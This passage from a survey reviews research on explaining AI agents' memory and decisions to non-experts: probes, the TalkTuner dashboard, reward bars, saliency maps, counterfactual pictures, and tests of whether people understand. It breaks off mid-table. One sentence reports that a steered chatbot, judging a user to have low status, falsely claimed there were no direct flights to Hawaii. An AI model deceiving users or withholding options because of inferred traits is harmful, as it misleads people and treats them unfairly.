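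The words can also be wrong without harming the agent. In a simple grid world, the agent sees either a ball or a key in the first room and has to choose the matching object at the end of a corridor. CLIP mostly labelled the ball "miner" and the key "narrow". The agent still learned the task quickly, because it needed only a different word for each object. Someone reading "miner" in the log might conclude that the agent had misperceived the room and was about to fail. CLIP did better with more realistic scenes, but the results depended heavily on the choice of image network. In one set of simple 3D worlds, one version of CLIP recognised shapes and colours, while another ranked unrelated words highest.

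Putting memory into readable words does little harm to the agent's performance. The best comparison is with HELMv2, an earlier agent of similar design whose memory receives numbers that no one can read. Semantic HELM matched it on the simple 3D worlds and clearly beat it on the Psychlab task. Dreamerv2, an agent of a different design, did better than Semantic HELM on the 3D worlds. It also averaged slightly higher on a survival game (0.168 against 0.155 on a scale relative to human players), but neither agent was significantly better there than one with no memory. Running time is a clearer drawback, because every step has to pass through the language model. In all these experiments, Paischer and colleagues measured the agents' scores but did not have people read a memory and answer questions about it.

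In *ABBEL* (2025), a language model acts on a written belief, a short text about the current situation, instead of the full history of the task. In Wordle, for example, where the player has to find a secret five-letter word, the model runs twice at every step, once to write the belief and once to choose a guess. The belief contains everything the model retains from earlier guesses, so a reader can see all of it. The calculation that turns the belief into the next guess still happens in activations, which remain unreadable. A written belief is probably the easiest form of agent memory for a lay person to read, but it suits agents built around a language model and doesn't help with an existing agent whose memory is 128 numbers.

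### Labels on a chatbot's picture of its user

Probes can translate a model's internal states without changing the model. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that uses probes to show the chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, a now outdated transformer, so the probes read activations rather than recurrent memory.

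To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations with known users. They had language models play the users, which produced 13,900 conversations, and they used GPT-4 to check most of the labels. After the user's last message they added an unfinished sentence of the form "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the chatbot's activation at its last token. This is a list X of 5,120 numbers. A probe multiplies it by a list of learned weights θ and converts the sum into a probability:

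p(X) = σ(X · θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

Each probe distinguishes one category, such as "older adult", from all the others in its group. To take an invented example, if X is (0, 1, 0) and θ is (2, -1, 2), the sum of their products is -1 and the probability is 0.27.

The same approach gives a way to change the estimate. The system adds a vector v to the activations, multiplied by a chosen strength N:

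new X = X + N × v

In the invented example, v can be θ shortened to length 1, or (2/3, -1/3, 2/3). With N = 1, the sum rises from -1 to 2 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.88. In the real system, Chen and colleagues set N to 8 and applied the change to ten of the model's layers. For v, they used the weights of a second set of probes, trained on the last token of the user's message. For each attribute, they tested the changes on 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then judged which setting had produced each of two answers.

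| Attribute | Reading accuracy | Successful changes, second set of probes | Successful changes, reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 96% | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 97% | 93% |

The reading accuracies are slightly inflated because, for each attribute, they come from the layer that scored best on the same conversations used to measure accuracy. They also measure how well a probe recovers a role played by a language model, and a model playing an "older adult" may be more typical of the group than a real older adult is.

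A high score may also be weaker evidence about the model than it seems. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared probe scores from four well-known studies, including this one, with what a simple classifier can predict from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. The scores also don't show whether the chatbot uses its estimates, a limit of such probes that *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The changes in the table are partial evidence that it does. For example, when Chen and colleagues set the user's status to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed that there were none.

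### How 19 people used the dashboard

Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people, 11 women and 8 men. Sixteen were students or researchers, most had a background in science or technology, and all had used chatbots before. They were lay people only in that reading activations was not their job. Each asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task in an ordinary chat window, one with the panel visible, and one with the panel and buttons for changing the estimates.

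After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right for 70.4 per cent of men's attributes and 58.6 per cent of women's. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check the accuracy of that gauge.

The chatbot's estimate of a user can be wrong and still help that person understand its answers. One man kept receiving suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman, which explained the suggestions.

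Nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour, often by changing a setting and comparing the answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his status to low, and received a plan for eight days. Another noticed that answers became much shorter when they changed the level of education or status. Three found that answers were longer and more detailed with the gender set to male. Jaunet and colleagues ran the same kind of test by erasing memory elements, but these participants could do it with one click. They also noticed effects the researchers had not expected.

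Participants wanted to see the estimates, with an average of 6.11 on a seven-point scale, and seven said the panel made the chatbot more transparent. But five said they were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot infer such things about them. Wrong estimates frustrated some women, and one participant said a poor user might dislike having to set the status to "low" by hand. Seven worried about privacy, including the possible use of the estimates for advertising. Ten said their trust in the chatbot depended on whether the estimates were correct, though several trusted it less after discovering stereotyped answers.

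All of this evidence concerns people's attitudes and what they do with such a panel. It does not measure comprehension, because no one was asked a question with a correct answer, such as which of two replies the chatbot would give after a setting changed. The biases participants reported are suggestive, but Chen and colleagues did not count how often someone mistook ordinary variation between answers for bias.

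Using the buttons may require even less understanding than reading the panel. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) built controls for preferences such as budget or luxury, which add a vector to the activations as TalkTuner does. One version is a slider, and another sets the strength from a few choices the user makes beforehand. A third adjusts it in the background from the tone of the user's replies, so the user has nothing to see. In a study with 14 people, these controls showed some promise for matching users' preferences better than written instructions alone. But somebody who moves the slider and gets cheaper restaurants can learn what the slider does without knowing anything about the state behind it.

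### Later displays of a chatbot's traits

Two studies from the MIT Media Lab examined the chatbot's own traits, such as empathy or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), rather than its representation of the user. In the first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 online participants wrote instructions for a chatbot that would provide emotional support. About half of them saw a circular chart of the traits the instructions would produce, calculated from the activations of a small Llama model.

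Before seeing any chart, participants predicted the model's traits. They misjudged 11 of the 15 that the researchers could analyse, mostly by overestimating empathy, honesty and encouragement and underestimating sycophancy. This shows that people guess badly without help, or at least that their guesses differ from the model's internal scores. Participants didn't repeat their predictions after seeing the chart, so these results don't show whether they could read it.

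Participants who had the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. They also reported more trust in their chatbot than those without it (5.60 against 5.13). But they revised their instructions no more often, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. The extra trust is a doubtful benefit without better prediction, particularly as some gauges were weak. The score for hallucination (invented facts) was only loosely related to the level the researchers had asked for in test instructions, with an R² of 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

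The second study comes closer to measuring comprehension. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested 246 online participants with a larger Llama model and six traits. For each trait they found a direction v in the activations by subtracting the average for responses with the opposite trait from the average for responses with the trait. The score at each turn is how far the current activation a extends in that direction:

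score = (a · v) / |v|²

Every participant had two ten-minute conversations, the first without a display. In the second, some had no display, some saw a chart calculated once from the chatbot's instructions, and some saw a live chart that changed after every message, with a graph of each trait over time. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on all six traits. The researchers measured each person's error by comparing these ratings with the average internal scores, both on a scale from -1 to 1. They squared the six differences, averaged them and took the square root, so a person who was off by 0.6 on every trait would have an error of 0.6.

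Without a display, typical errors in the first session were between 0.6 and 0.7, and people were slightly further off after talking to the chatbot than before. In the second session, people with either chart had smaller errors than those without, by about a third of a standard deviation. Errors were smaller with the live chart than with the fixed one by a similar margin. Only people who never saw a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, although the comparison did not justify this.

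These gains are modest, and they depend on what counts as the right answer. The live chart displayed the same scores that the researchers later used to grade participants' ratings. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not simply copy the scores, because they had to judge the whole conversation rather than a single turn. That is fair, but the task still tests whether people can read a chart and report what it showed, not whether they can predict what the chatbot will say next.

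One participant with the live chart ignored it and judged the chatbot from its replies. They found it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal empathy score had been negative at every turn, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. The researchers had good evidence that the scores followed the trait levels set in test instructions, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. But they had no independent judgement of whether the replies in this conversation were kind, so it is unclear whether the participant or the score was wrong.

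## The case for explaining behaviour and goals instead of memory

The participant who ignored the chart and judged the chatbot by its replies did what people usually do with machines, and the third approach treats this as sensible. Someone who works beside a warehouse robot wants to know what it will do next, why it took the long way round and how to make it do something else. According to *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), people mostly look for explanations in terms of goals, desires and rewards, rather than the details of the situation that led to a single action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* adds that users without AI training can't retrain an agent but can change its surroundings. A warehouse worker could swap a pallet whose colour confuses the robot, so it helps to be told about the pallet rather than element 17.

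### Splitting a score into its parts

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the most detailed test of this approach. The agent played a simple strategy game on a map with four quadrants. At each of 14 decision points, it had to attack the object in one quadrant. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies suffered damage. On its first move, for example, it earned 21 points for damaging its target and 100 for destroying it. After destroying something, it moved to a new map with its remaining health.

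The agent chooses by estimating Q(s, a), the total points it can expect from now on if it takes action a in situation s. Points further in the future count for less. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. A single total shows which action the agent prefers, but not why. Reward decomposition therefore trains a separate network for each type of reward c and adds up their estimates:

Q(s, a) = sum over c of Q_c(s, a)

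The numbers in this example are invented, and the game's two other reward types are left at zero.

| Expected points from | Attack the large enemy fort | Attack the small enemy fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | +60 | +20 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | +30 | +100 |
| Friendly forts damaged | -10 | -35 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | -10 | -45 |
| Total | +70 | +40 |

The agent attacks the large fort. Someone who considered only the enemy forts would expect it to attack the small one, which is worth 120 points compared with 90 for the large one. But the agent also expects to lose 80 points from harm to friendly forts if it attacks the small fort, and only 20 if it attacks the large one. Anderson and colleagues displayed these components as bars. The bars have clear names because the designers chose the reward types before training, so nobody can simply add them to an agent trained without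 those types.

The study also used saliency maps. The software altered one property of an object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or changing its health by 30 per cent, and marked the objects for which this most affected an estimate. It did this for five properties and for every bar, so a decision with six reward types and four possible targets could have up to 120 maps.

Anderson and colleagues studied 124 participants from Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of the participants, 78 per cent had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games, so most knew the type of task but not the technology. Everyone saw the map, the score and the agent's moves. One group saw nothing else, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw both. At each decision, participants predicted the agent's target,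 then saw its move and any explanation. At the end they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four basic concepts, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = .005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5 times in 1,000). People who saw only one of the two did not do significantly better than people who saw neither. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the difference was significant (p = .012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not (p = .086).

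The bars also showed that the trained agent expected large penalties for attacking friends. Participants could not see this by watching the agent, because it apparently never attacked a friend unless it had no other choice. It had learned to expect these penalties during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random to explore. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all of them had seen the bars. The evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps, but so had about half of all participants.

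### Why good descriptions did not bring good predictions

The predictions showed no such advantage. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75 per cent of the people without explanations were right, so explanations could add little. At two others, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing. Everyone who had only reward bars got one of these wrong. The right answer depended on how much weight the agent gave to its own health, which the saliency maps could show.

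At three further decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. One person without explanations correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. No group improved over the session.

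The results for describing and predicting the agent's behaviour differed partly because the two tasks draw on different knowledge. Participants made each prediction before they saw the bars for that decision, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier maps to a new one. The written test gave credit for saying that the agent maximises its future score, which is useful to know but doesn't reveal which of four targets has the highest estimate. The layout of the bars may also have taught this principle by itself, since it shows several values that add up to a total. The lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because 14 decisions may be too few for anyone to learn much.

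### Causes, influences and expectations

Shorter explanations have done better at helping users predict what an agent will do. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explained an agent that played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. The researchers drew a graph by hand to show which variables influence which others, and the software learned the strength of each link during training. A user could then ask why the agent had built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent had one depot, and the software calculated that having three would favour building barracks. It answered that more depots would serve the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

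In their experiment, 120 online participants watched five short clips and asked questions about them. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know". The group with causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, against 8.53 for the group with no explanation and 8.97 for a group that saw only which variables an action was likely to increase. Both differences were significant. With no credit for "I don't know", the averages correspond to about 5.5 correct answers out of 8 with causal explanations, a modest gain over the 4.2 without any. The explanations did not significantly increase trust or participants' ratings of their own understanding.

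Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with the hand-drawn graph. They trained an extra network alongside the agent for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object. Each network learns how strongly its source influences each situation:

U_c(s, a) = abs(r_c) + γ × max over a' of U_c(s', a')

Here r_c is the reward from source c, s' is the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Dropping the minus sign turns a penalty into a measure of influence, so the value rises as the agent approaches a danger. When a user asks why the agent did not go down, the software simulates both routes, compares the influences along them, and replies that the lower route passes near dangerous blue obstacles.

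In one test, 81 online participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down in three small mazes. In the first maze, the software assigned the danger after each person had chosen, so that everyone was wrong. Of the 21 people who then received experiential explanations, 18 got both remaining mazes right, compared with 11 of the 20 who saw only the correct answers. The advantage over two other kinds of explanation, a map of the agent's estimates and a comparison of average estimates, was not significant. The experiential explanation named the dangerous object, which was the same in the later mazes. People therefore had to remember one fact from one maze to the next, which is easier than predicting an agent with several competing aims.

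The 2025 study of world-model explanations examined agents' failures. A world model is a network that predicts the result of an action. The researchers trained a second one, which runs in reverse, to generate a picture of the surroundings in which the agent would have taken the action the user expected. Their agents made coffee from a fictional recipe in a small grid world, which the researchers then changed. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so they had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. The 33 people in the control group saw a video and four still images. The 37 in the treatment group also saw a generated picture beside each still.

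| Change | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Needed object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Needed object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Needed object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

These are large gains. People with the pictures also took no longer on average, reported less mental effort and were more satisfied and trusting. But the researchers had deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging world, so a picture of what it expected was likely to resemble that world before the change. Participants could have found the answer by comparing two images, without understanding anything about how the agent makes decisions. A control group shown an ordinary picture of the original world would have helped measure how much of the gain came from this comparison.

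An abstracted trajectory summarises an episode as a few still images in order. In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) used a network to convert each game image into a short list of numbers. They grouped images that were similar in appearance and close in time, and displayed one image for each group. Users could follow the images on a map or along a slider.

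Nine people tested the display. None was an expert in reinforcement learning, but all came from computer science, so they were not ordinary lay people. They watched an animation of an Atari game and had to pick the matching episode from six, shown either as full animations or as abstracted versions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, but with nine people a considerable difference could easily go undetected. Most found the slider useful, but opinions on the map were divided. The task tested whether people could recognise an episode, which they could do without understanding why the agent acted as it did.

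### An action that depends on something seen long ago

None of these experiments tested an explanation of an action caused by something the agent had seen much earlier in the episode. Anderson and colleagues' agent saw the whole map. The maze agents had a limited view but no recurrent memory. The coffee-making agents carried an encoded history, but they failed because their training had not prepared them for the changed world. Yet *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) describes behaviour that depends on past observations as inherently harder to explain, because the agent's response to the same view can change over time.

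In another invented episode, the Doom agent passes the blue sphere in a side room at step 60 but cannot collect it yet. At step 300 it has the other three items and stands at a junction with only walls in view. It turns left, towards the side room, and a user asks why.

The formula for a common type of saliency map shows exactly what would be missing. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the current image and measure how much the agent's scores for its possible actions change:

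S(t, i, j) = ½ × |π(I_1, ..., I_t) - π(I_1, ..., I'_t)|²

I_t is the image at step t, I'_t is the same image blurred around position (i, j), and π is the list of action scores. Every earlier image is the same in both terms, so the agent enters step t with the same memory state. Its memory of the sphere therefore favours turning left in both terms, and the map may mark only the edge of a wall, which a user could mistake for the reason for the turn.

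This limitation matters less when the cause is on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues trained a Breakout agent to rely on extra pixels that revealed the best move, then showed 31 students videos of this agent and a normal one. The share who correctly chose the normal agent as more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent when they saw saliency maps. The researchers also shrank the whole memory state by 1 per cent and measured the effect, which in Pong and Breakout was greatest just before the ball reached the paddle. They cautioned that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, and that memory may need very different visual tools. Their test can suggest when memory matters, but it can't identify the past event involved.

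The table gives the likely result of adapting each method to the agent at the junction.

| Explanation | What the user would probably see | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Marks on the walls or the opening | The sphere, which is not in the image |
| Reward bars | A higher value for collecting the sphere if the agent turns left | Why the agent expects to find it there |
| Causal explanation | "To collect the sphere" | The sighting, unless the researchers had included it as a variable |
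| Experiential explanation | The left route has more influence from the sphere | The source of that influence |
| World-model picture | A view that would have made the agent turn right | The sighting at step 60 |
| Abstracted trajectory | Stills from the episode, possibly including the sphere | Whether the sighting affected the turn |

Several of these would reveal the agent's goal, which may be all the user wanted. Only the trajectory could show the sighting, and only if the grouping kept an image from that moment. The user would still have to guess the connection, because an agent that always turns left at junctions would produce the same images.

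Some explanation methods leave out the past. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, generate altered images of the game Pacman in which an agent would have moved differently. The agent normally receives the four most recent images, but the method alters only the latest one and tests the result by giving the agent four copies of it. The altered images helped people understand what different agents were pursuing, with an average score of 1.65 out of 3 compared with 0.8 without them, but did not help people choose the right agent for a task. Since four identical images show no movement, the method can't explain a decision that depends on what has just changed, let alone on something seen 240 steps earlier.

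One could apply the blurring formula to earlier images, replaying the rest of the episode each time. Testing Greydanus and colleagues' images of 80 by 80 pixels in patches of 5 by 5 would take 256 tests for every past step, or about 77,000 for 300 steps. This might still miss the sphere, because if the sphere was in view for ten steps, blurring it in one image leaves nine others from which the agent could learn its position. Saving the saliency map from step 60 might not help either, since in one episode that Jaunet and colleagues recorded, the map did not mark the sphere when the agent met it too early.

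A simpler test needs no access to the memory. The researcher runs a second episode without the sphere in the side room at step 60, keeping everything else the agent sees the same until the junction. If the agent now turns right, seeing the sphere earlier changed its choice. A person who knows Doom could propose this test and understand the result, but someone must first suspect that the sphere matters and have a simulator in which to remove it.

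Agents built on language models have a written record of their past, which makes it easier to search. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) treats each action as a response to the full history of inputs and earlier actions, and divides that history into parts that might have contributed to the action. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a user ask a specific question about an action, such as which rule permitted an agent to cancel a flight or where it got the reservation number. The system identified the correct source step in 64.5 per cent of cases, compared with 60.4 per cent for the best general-purpose model tested. This comes closest to what the user at the junction needs. But the system uses separate models to search the record and has no access to the agent's internal calculations. It can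 find where the reservation number first appeared, but that does not show what the agent retained or used. The Doom agent's history also consists of images, so somebody would have to describe them in writing before they could be searched this way.

### When a summary is enough

Supporters of the third approach can reply that the user at the junction rarely needs any of this. A person can learn by watching that the agent "remembers where it saw things and goes back for them", which describes its use of memory well enough to predict many future turns. *Model-agnostic Trajectory Abstraction and Visualization Method for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Takagi's dissertation, defends this kind of learning with the example of pilots who assess an autonomous aircraft. They know flying but cannot use displays designed for AI experts, and short clips of an agent's behaviour can give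 people a working mental model of it. The dissertation also acknowledges that watching works less well in long or complex tasks, because visual memory is limited. A viewer might forget, for example, a sighting 240 steps before the turn.

The reply is convincing for everyday use, provided that someone has tested the summary in situations where it could fail. *Intention-aware policy graphs* warns that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous. For example, the Pong agent that Danesh and colleagues analysed seemed to play purposefully, but a fixed routine that ignored the ball scored just as well. Similarly, the summary "it goes back for the sphere" could be wrong if the agent searches rooms in a fixed order. Moving the sphere between episodes would reveal the mistake without anyone reading a memory element.

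A summary is less useful after an accident, when investigators need to explain a single action. If a robot drives into a closed corridor, a general rule about its behaviour cannot show whether it had lost the information about the closure or still held it but failed to use it. Repeated simulator runs can show whether an earlier warning sign affects the robot's route, but a robot that ignores the sign would behave the same way in both cases, so investigators would have to examine its memory to tell which occurred.

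## How to measure whether a person has understood

An investigator may need to know whether a robot lost a warning from its memory or ignored it, while a colleague may want to know where the robot will go next. Researchers taking the three approaches to an agent's memory disagree partly because they count different things as understanding. A specialist using DRLViz has understood a memory element when they can say what it records and their description remains accurate in further episodes. Researchers who translate memory into labels mostly ask whether people can read the labels or find them useful. Researchers who explain behaviour ask whether people can name the agent's goal or predict its next move. A report that "non-experts understood the agent" therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers tested understanding.

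### Where the tests come from

Most of the tests are older than the current interest in AI. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) collects methods that psychologists and educators had used to study how people understand machines and other complex systems. In some, people explain in their own words how a system works, or predict what it will do in a test case and give their reasons. In a "glitch detector" task, they look for mistakes in an explanation.

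*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests in which people make predictions about a machine-learning model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change to produce a different one.

Hoffman and colleagues warn that these methods may give different results. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior any better, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or incorrect idea of how it worked. They therefore recommend using more than one method.

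### What each test can miss

A description in someone's own words gives the fullest picture of their mental model, but a researcher has to turn it into a score. In Anderson and colleagues' 124-participant strategy-game study, two researchers marked the same fifth of the answers, and one marked the rest once they agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. This agreement makes the scores repeatable, but it does not show that the rubric measures understanding. A player with a good intuitive understanding of the agent may struggle to put it into words, while another may earn marks for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score, which is true of almost any agent trained by reinforcement learning.

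Predicting the next action is easier to mark, because the agent's own choice is the correct answer. But some choices are easy to guess without understanding the agent. For example, an agent halfway down a corridor will usually keep going. The explanation may also contain the answer. In *ReShap* (2026), participants look at a scene from an Atari game and a readable version of the agent's decision rules, then work out the action by hand. This shows whether people can follow the rules in front of them, but they may remember nothing about the agent afterwards.

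Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their prediction tests to avoid such problems:

- They tested people on different examples from the ones they had explained.
- They measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- They included equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that people could not succeed by giving the true answer.
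- They required an answer every time.

With these precautions, most benefits were too small or uncertain to establish. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people as having high or low incomes. Listing the features that most influenced a decision about income produced the clearest gain, raising accuracy by about 11 percentage points from an average of 71 per cent. Such lists raised accuracy on film reviews by only 1 point, which is well within the range of chance.

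Questions about a changed situation are harder to answer from habit. Hase and Bansal used a variant of counterfactual simulation in which people saw the model's answer for one input and predicted its answer for an edited version. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a similar test for teams of agents, in which users saw a map where a task had failed, read which conditions the agents had not met, and made a prediction about a second map. Another refinement, from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), is to ask for the same prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. A human predictor may improve just from a second look, so the test also needs a group that answers twice without any explanation. The result also depends on which change the researchers choose. For example, repainting a pallet tests whether people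 understand how the robot responds to colour, but not whether they understand its memory.

To test whether people can identify an agent's goal, researchers train several agents with different rewards, so they know the right answer for each. Huber and colleagues did this with three Pacman agents and asked people to select up to two objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. A correct answer doesn't show whether the person understands the agent's memory, because a Doom agent that has lost its record of where it saw the blue sphere still has the goal of collecting it.

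Asking people to find an agent's fault comes closer to what an investigator does. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports a study of 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. They watched videos of two agents playing Space Invaders, one of which could not see its own ship because the researchers had masked part of the screen. The participants then studied 20 screenshots, each paired with another picture in which the agent would have acted differently. For half of the participants, software generated this second picture by altering the screenshot. In this group, the share who picked out the flawed agent rose from 57 per cent after the videos to 90 per cent after the pictures, and the share who could name the blind spot rose from zero to 60 per cent. The other half saw the most similar real screens from earlier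 games instead. The share of them who picked out the flawed agent fell from 63 to 47 per cent, though a fall of this size could be due to chance.

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, set a harder task that is closer to reading a memory, because the faults were in the agent's internal forecasts rather than its moves. The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had never taken an AI class. They saw a diagram of the future positions the agent had considered, with its estimated chance of winning from each, and had to find ten known errors. In one, the agent expected two units from a building that can produce only one per round. A person who knows the rules can recognise this error without understanding neural networks.

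Everyone saw the same diagram, but about half of the participants also answered a fixed series of questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. This group found 23 per cent of the errors on average, compared with 8 per cent for the others. Of the problems they reported, 18 per cent matched a known error, compared with 12 per cent for the others. The questions helped considerably, but people still missed most of the errors, even though the researchers had exaggerated those that were too small to notice easily. The scoring may slightly understate what participants found, because a real flaw outside the list of ten would earn no credit.

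Knowledge tests measure what a person has learned about the subject. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, gave 189 online participants practice choosing the best age for people to claim US Social Security benefits. After each case, every participant saw the right answer, and one group saw only that. A second group also read an empty explanation, such as a statement that the best age depends on the factors provided. A third also read a useful one, for example that somebody with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. On ten new cases without help, the average error was 2.87 years with no explanation, 3.05 with an empty one and 2.52 with a useful one. Useful explanations were significantly better than empty ones. Compared with no explanation, they significantly raised the bonus participants earned for accuracy but did not significantly reduce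 the average error.

This works as a test of understanding the system because the system's only job is to calculate the best age. It would not work for a game-playing agent, because an experienced Doom player could answer every question about the game correctly without having learned anything about how this particular agent plays it.

### What self-ratings measure

It's much easier to ask people whether they have understood, and researchers still often do. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, assesses explainability by whether participants agree that the explanations helped them understand the agents, were satisfying and contained enough information. The PatchLens study of language models also collected self-ratings.

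Hoffman and colleagues developed a widely used questionnaire of this kind. To check that it could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, they asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote the bad ones, which included irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. The good versions scored higher on average (42.75 against 30.00), but with so few people the difference was only marginally significant. At best, this shows that people can recognise an obviously poor explanation, not that they can recognise a fluent one that explains nothing.

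The Social Security study suggests that people often can't tell whether an explanation has helped them. Participants were equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were useful or empty. In the Space Invaders study, all 60 participants said they had found the explanations useful, including the group whose accuracy fell. Huber and colleagues' participants were better at identifying what mattered to an agent when they saw altered images, but they were no more satisfied. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's ratings of an explanation predicted how much it would help them.

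But self-ratings may still indicate which people are doing well, even if they're a poor way to choose between two explanations. In Shymanski and colleagues' study, people who made smaller errors on the test gave higher ratings to the explanations they had received, with a moderate correlation of 0.32.

### The argument for objective measures

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that an explanation has a purpose and an audience, so researchers should test whether that audience can use it for that purpose. The paper calls an explanation actionable if it can affect what people do. Self-ratings alone can't establish this. Ratings may also depend on how researchers word the questions and whom they ask, which makes studies hard to repeat or compare.

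The tests Gyevnar and Towers propose include predicting an agent's next action, its overall goal or its sub-goal (what it is trying to achieve over the next few actions), and working out what would have to change for it to act differently. For people who work alongside an agent, researchers can measure how well the team does or how often its members get in each other's way. Gyevnar and Towers note that predicting one action is of little use for understanding an agent that takes thousands, and that testing overall goals requires several separately trained agents. They also know of no objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, which is a serious gap for anyone studying memory because "going back for the sphere" is a sub-goal.

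Self-ratings can supplement performance tests. They show which explanations people prefer and may therefore adopt. Researchers can also compare ratings with performance to find out whether people's confidence is justified. If it isn't, an explanation may leave people worse off than no explanation, because they now firmly believe something false about the agent.

The argument is convincing up to a point, but actionability differs from understanding. A false account of an agent can improve people's predictions as long as the situations are ordinary.

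### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

Towers and three other researchers put the goal test into practice. In Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, 100 online participants from North America and the UK tried to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pacman. In this game, the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts, and an energy pill makes the ghosts edible for a short time. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of four goals:

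- eat dots (1 point for each dot)
- eat energy pills and ghosts (1 point for each)
- survive (half a point for every time step alive)
- lose a life (minus half a point for every time step alive)

For each question, participants saw a moment from the game and an explanation of one agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent had and rated their confidence. After a short introduction and a comprehension question, they answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, which gave 16 answers per person and 400 per type. The researchers used the same 20 game moments for all four agents, so the picture alone gave no clue to the goal. Anyone who ignored the explanation would be right 25 per cent of the time on average, even if they favoured one goal when guessing.

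With 400 independent guesses, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed percentage and the true one) would be:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 0.0217, or about 2.2 percentage points

| Explanation | What participants saw | Accuracy | Standard errors from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
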